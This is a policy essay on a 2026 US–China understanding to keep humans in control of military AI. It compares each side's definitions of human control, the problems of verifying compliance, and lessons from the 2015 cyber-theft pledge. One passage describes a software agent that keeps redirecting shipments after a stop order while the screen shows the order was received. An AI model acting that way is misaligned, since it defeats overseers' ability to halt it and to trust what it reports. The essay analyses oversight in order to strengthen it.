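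The leaders did put other things in writing that day. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The quoted wording dates from the Cold War, and all three governments had used it before. Wording on military AI would have been new, and their officials would have had to agree on what it meant.

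### "Involved", "major" and "autonomous"

Suppose an admiral orders an attack on an enemy's air defences. Over the next three days, 400 drones find and strike targets without anyone approving the individual strikes. Bessent's second version would allow this, because a person launched the operation. The first half of his first version would not, because it requires people to be involved in "any" military decision. Under the second half, it depends on whether each strike counts as a major action or only the attack as a whole.

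The broadest version can hardly be meant literally. Both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would often be too slow, and neither is likely to give them up. The agreement must therefore allow some machine decisions, and which ones it allows depends on what the three undefined words mean.

The word "involved" could describe an officer who studies a target for ten minutes, one who presses a button after twenty seconds, or an admiral who gives the order and takes no further part. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes broad agreement that simply approving an AI system's suggestions is not enough when lives are at stake, but Bessent's remarks do not rule out that kind of approval.

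"Major" might refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the importance of the target. These measures can conflict. A single small drone that hits a radar for detecting nuclear missiles is a minor action by the first two measures but could start a nuclear crisis. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) observes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

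The meaning of "autonomous weapons" is disputed even within the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that nobody can agree on a definition while the Pentagon pushes to build AI into its weapons.

### The same words in two glossaries

Two months before Shenzhen, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for a shared definition of meaningful human control so that the two countries could not use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, The Straits Times reported.

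The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, in which Jiang takes part, has already shown how far apart the definitions can be. Its American and Chinese experts wrote separate glossaries of AI terms. Brookings (2024) published the American one and has added to it since. Tsinghua CISS began the Chinese one in *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and continued it in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Neither is official policy, although both borrow from government documents.

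The American experts take meaningful human control to mean that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough to be sure the action is lawful, and that the weapon's testing and their own training give them effective control. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that people confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. Unlike the American definition, which mostly concerns what the person knows, this one concerns when the person steps in.

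The next table applies the definitions to five invented cases. The answers are interpretations.

| Case | Question | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer confirms each target and each strike, but has no idea why the software chose them | Meaningful human control? | No | Probably |
| A trained, well-informed operator sends a tested missile into an area, where it picks a warship by itself | Meaningful human control? | Probably | No |
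| A drone picks its own targets while an operator watches and can cancel | Autonomous weapon? | Yes | Yes, but an "acceptable" one |
| A patrol boat leaves its route until its operators stop it | Loss of control? | Probably not | Yes |
| A chatbot teaches a terrorist to make a chemical weapon | Loss of control? | No | Yes |

Each side's definition is stricter than the other's in some respect. The Chinese definition would forbid the missile that the American one allows, while an ignorant officer would be acceptable only under the Chinese one. If the two governments jointly promised meaningful human control, each could keep the weapons its own definition allows and accuse the other of cheating.

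The American and Chinese definitions of loss of control differ in scope. The American entry covers situations in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese entry also covers a system that fails to pursue the objectives people intended, even if they could still intervene, and it covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If the two governments used the term in the rules for their planned incident channel, China might expect a notice about the chatbot and the United States might not think to send one.

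Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, also suggests borrowing two tests from international law on when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips the group and also organises or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. A navy that planned the 400 drones' mission would meet the first test, but it would meet the second only if it ordered each strike. Xi's phrase "under human control" could mean either kind of control.

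The two sides do not even use the same name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House announced in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump said again in November that Xi liked it. Yet Xinhua's English report on the Shenzhen meeting refers to artificial intelligence, and in the Chinese glossary "SI" stands for swarm intelligence. Most researchers use superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than people, so if a joint text forbade "super intelligence" to act autonomously, a Chinese official could argue that it did not apply to the fairly simple software in today's drones.

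Describing what a weapon does can help avoid such disputes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that high-level policy is not enough and proposes a definition of AI-powered autonomous weapons based on their behaviour. The United States and China could, for example, agree that an officer must approve each attack on a ship or aircraft with people on board. This would be much clearer than "involved", but harder to accept, because American policy does not require a person to approve every target.

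### Why compliance is hard to check

Suppose a navy's uncrewed boats can be set either to send an officer a picture of the target and wait for approval, or to fire at once. The hull, sensors and missiles are the same in both settings, so satellite images would show how many boats there are but not which setting they are using.

The navy could also switch the whole fleet from one option to the other in minutes, whereas a country that secretly builds extra missiles needs months, which gives its rival time to notice and respond. Even a navy that intended to keep its promise might want the second option available in case jamming cut the link to its officers. Its rival would then have to judge its intentions, because the navy could always break the promise.

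An inspector with full access could learn more, but would need to see the boat's software, how it receives updates and the orders given to its crews on shore. That information would also show how the boat recognises a target, and therefore how to fool it. The inspection would establish only what the software did that day, and an update could change it the next. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in general, whose capabilities are hard to measure and change extremely fast.

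Governments could still provide weaker evidence without giving inspectors full access.

Published doctrine reveals the least. A navy could publish which attacks need an officer's approval, what rank the officer must hold and how many sources of information the officer must check. A rival could then see whether exercises and training matched. Secretly following other rules would be awkward, because thousands of sailors would have to learn them and some might talk. But doctrine shows only what a force plans to do, and commanders may abandon it early in a war if the fighting goes badly. China also publishes much less of its doctrine than the United States does.

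**Demonstrations** can show that a control works. The navy might invite foreign officers to watch a boat wait for approval, or stop on command while someone jams its main radio link. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, proposes a more demanding test for defence programmes. Operators must show under stress that they can withdraw a system's authority, and independent records must confirm that it stopped. The article gives the example of a logistics program whose screen shows that the order to stop was received while another software agent keeps redirecting shipments. Visitors who saw only the screen would wrongly conclude that the shipments were no longer being redirected. Even a perfect demonstration cannot prove that a boat will wait for an officer's approval in a war.

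Logs could help an inquiry after an incident. Each boat would record what it detected, what it recommended and who approved the shot. To make later changes detectable, the navy could run each day's log through a standard formula that produces a short code, and send only the code to the rival. The code reveals nothing about the log, but if anyone changed even one word of the log, the two would no longer match. After an accident, the navy could show the relevant pages to a few investigators. This method cannot show that the log was accurate when it was recorded, or that no second boat was keeping a different one.

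Regular checks of such logs would catch only some violations. Suppose the navy recorded 500 attack decisions a year in exercises and its rival could inspect ten at random. The rival would almost certainly find a violation if half of the 500 decisions had been made without an officer, but the chance would fall to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if only 5% had. A navy that planned to remove officers from attack decisions only in wartime would pass every yearly check, because the logs would cover only exercises.

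These checks are still proposals. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi order their governments to work out how to implement and verify human control, starting with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) thinks the two countries might in future share some testing practices, within narrow limits. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, calls for commitments that other countries can verify. Checking published doctrine is the easiest first step, since it requires neither an agreement nor a visit.

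### The pressure to go faster

Both governments are building the forces that an understanding on human control would have to restrain. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Qi writes that Xi has repeatedly told the Chinese military to speed up "intelligentization" and wants its modernisation to be basically complete by 2035.

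Qi, who teaches at Peking University, fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He considers the problem worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states arm mainly out of fear, because each side also hopes AI will shift the balance in its favour. If he is right, mutual reassurance would not be enough, since a state that wants an advantage may automate even when it trusts its rival.

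The same expert can support both restraint and competition. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in a Chinese journal that American military AI threatens strategic stability and makes weapons less transparent. They want China to promote global rules and look for common interests with the United States, but also to strengthen its own AI-enabled combat power considerably. This is the same Jiang who later called for a shared definition. Wanting both rules and stronger forces is consistent, and many American experts would want both for their own country, so agreement on wording is unlikely to slow either side's programmes.

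On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent then announced the understanding. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported.

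Bessent argued on CNBC that the race for AI leadership does not affect the agreement on military use. He has a point, because a chip restriction does not force any army to remove an officer from its chain of approval. But a military that expects to have fewer or slower chips may try to save time in other ways, and removing an officer is an easy way to do that.

The restrictions also affect how China interprets American proposals on safety. Beijing sees many US technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times, and Xiao points out that Washington's AI plan emphasises "winning the AI race". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. A request to keep an officer in the loop can look to Beijing like part of an effort to keep that lead,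 especially if China hopes to make up for weaker technology with faster decisions.

The leaders kept talking despite the dispute. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport two days after the restrictions and still called for coordination on AI safety. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times the meeting was the friendliest of the year, but warned against "excessive illusions" because summits would not change America's basic choice to compete. The two governments can apparently keep discussing human control during a trade fight, but it is less clear that these discussions would lead them to accept a slower weapon.

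### What happened after the 2015 promise on cyber theft

The United States and China have agreed to restraints without verification before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Unlike the Shenzhen understanding, this promise appeared in both governments' published accounts in very similar words. The agreement provided for a hotline and regular meetings between senior officials, but no inspections.

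The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, a theft American officials linked to China. It would not have broken the agreement, because its purpose was probably intelligence and not profit. The agreement could forbid or allow a break-in at an aircraft maker, depending on whether the stolen designs went to a company or to the air force.

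In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the decline had started in 2014, more than a year before the promise. Another company, CrowdStrike, saw hackers it linked to the Chinese government try to enter seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, beginning the next day.

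The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in a long campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied it. Any effect the promise had was probably strongest for about two years.

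It is hard to know how much of the decline was due to the wording. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before the 2015 summit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the military and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. Some of the work may have moved to more skilled groups that investigators caught less often. The threat of sanctions probably did more than the wording, though the wording gave Xi a way to avoid them without admitting anything.

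The Shenzhen understanding is harder to enforce than the 2015 promise. In 2015, companies could search their own networks for stolen files, so finding evidence of cheating did not depend on Chinese cooperation. An American company cannot inspect a Chinese drone unit to see whether an officer approved a strike. The United States has also not announced any penalty for breaking the new understanding. It is therefore likely to affect military practice less than the 2015 promise affected cyber theft, unless the two governments strengthen it.

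### The case against engagement

Critics could object that such an agreement gives false assurance. An American commander might let drones fly closer to Chinese ships, believing that a Chinese officer would have to approve any shot. If the ships could fire by themselves, that belief would make a clash more likely. This is the most serious objection if armed forces change their plans because of the promise, but it is much weaker if planners keep assuming the worst, as they have every reason to do when they cannot verify it.

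Either government could also use agreed wording as propaganda, telling the Nairobi summit in April 2027 that it has already settled the question of human control and need not endorse anything else. This might persuade countries that know little about the details, particularly while there is no text for them to examine. But governments can make such claims without an agreement, and both already describe their own military AI as responsible.

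A sentence like Bessent's carries little risk of losing secrets because it reveals nothing about any weapon. But that risk is a strong argument against demonstrations and shared logs, from which a visitor could infer what a system detects and misses. Governments can reduce the risk by showing how a stop command works without revealing the targeting software.

Talks can also cause delay. The two countries took two years to get from a statement on nuclear weapons to an unwritten understanding on other military decisions, and their armed forces kept adding AI throughout. The talks did not cause that, and the understanding does not limit American weapons either. Delay would do harm if either government put off safeguards it could adopt alone, such as requiring a second source to confirm every alarm, because it hoped to trade them for a concession from the other.

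### The case for engagement

An agreed sentence can give governments a standard for judging conduct. Suppose a Chinese drone sinks an American patrol boat and it emerges that no officer took part. Washington could point to the Shenzhen understanding and ask who was involved, and other governments would find it harder to accept that the drone had merely followed its program. At present, though, Beijing could reply that Xi had promised only human control in general. Washington's argument would be much stronger if both governments published the same sentence, even a vague one, as they did in 2015.

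Discussing the wording also brings officials together before a crisis. Those who have debated what "involved" means will know whom to ask when a drone malfunctions, and what the other side is likely to mean by its answer. Qi suggests using such contacts only to establish whether an AI failure is real, contained or spreading, and leaving blame for later. This is realistic when an accident unfolds over days, as long as China's leaders allow their officials to reply.

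The least visible benefit of agreed wording may be that it helps people inside each government argue for human control. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US military's use of AI, Frudd reports, and Congress has not passed either. Kelly can now argue that the president has accepted the principle. A Chinese engineer who wants a drone to wait for approval can quote Xi, which is safer than quoting an American declaration. Neither argument will win if commanders are convinced that waiting would lose a war, but either could succeed in more ordinary cases, where the extra seconds hardly matter and somebody only needs a good reason to keep an officer's approval in the process.
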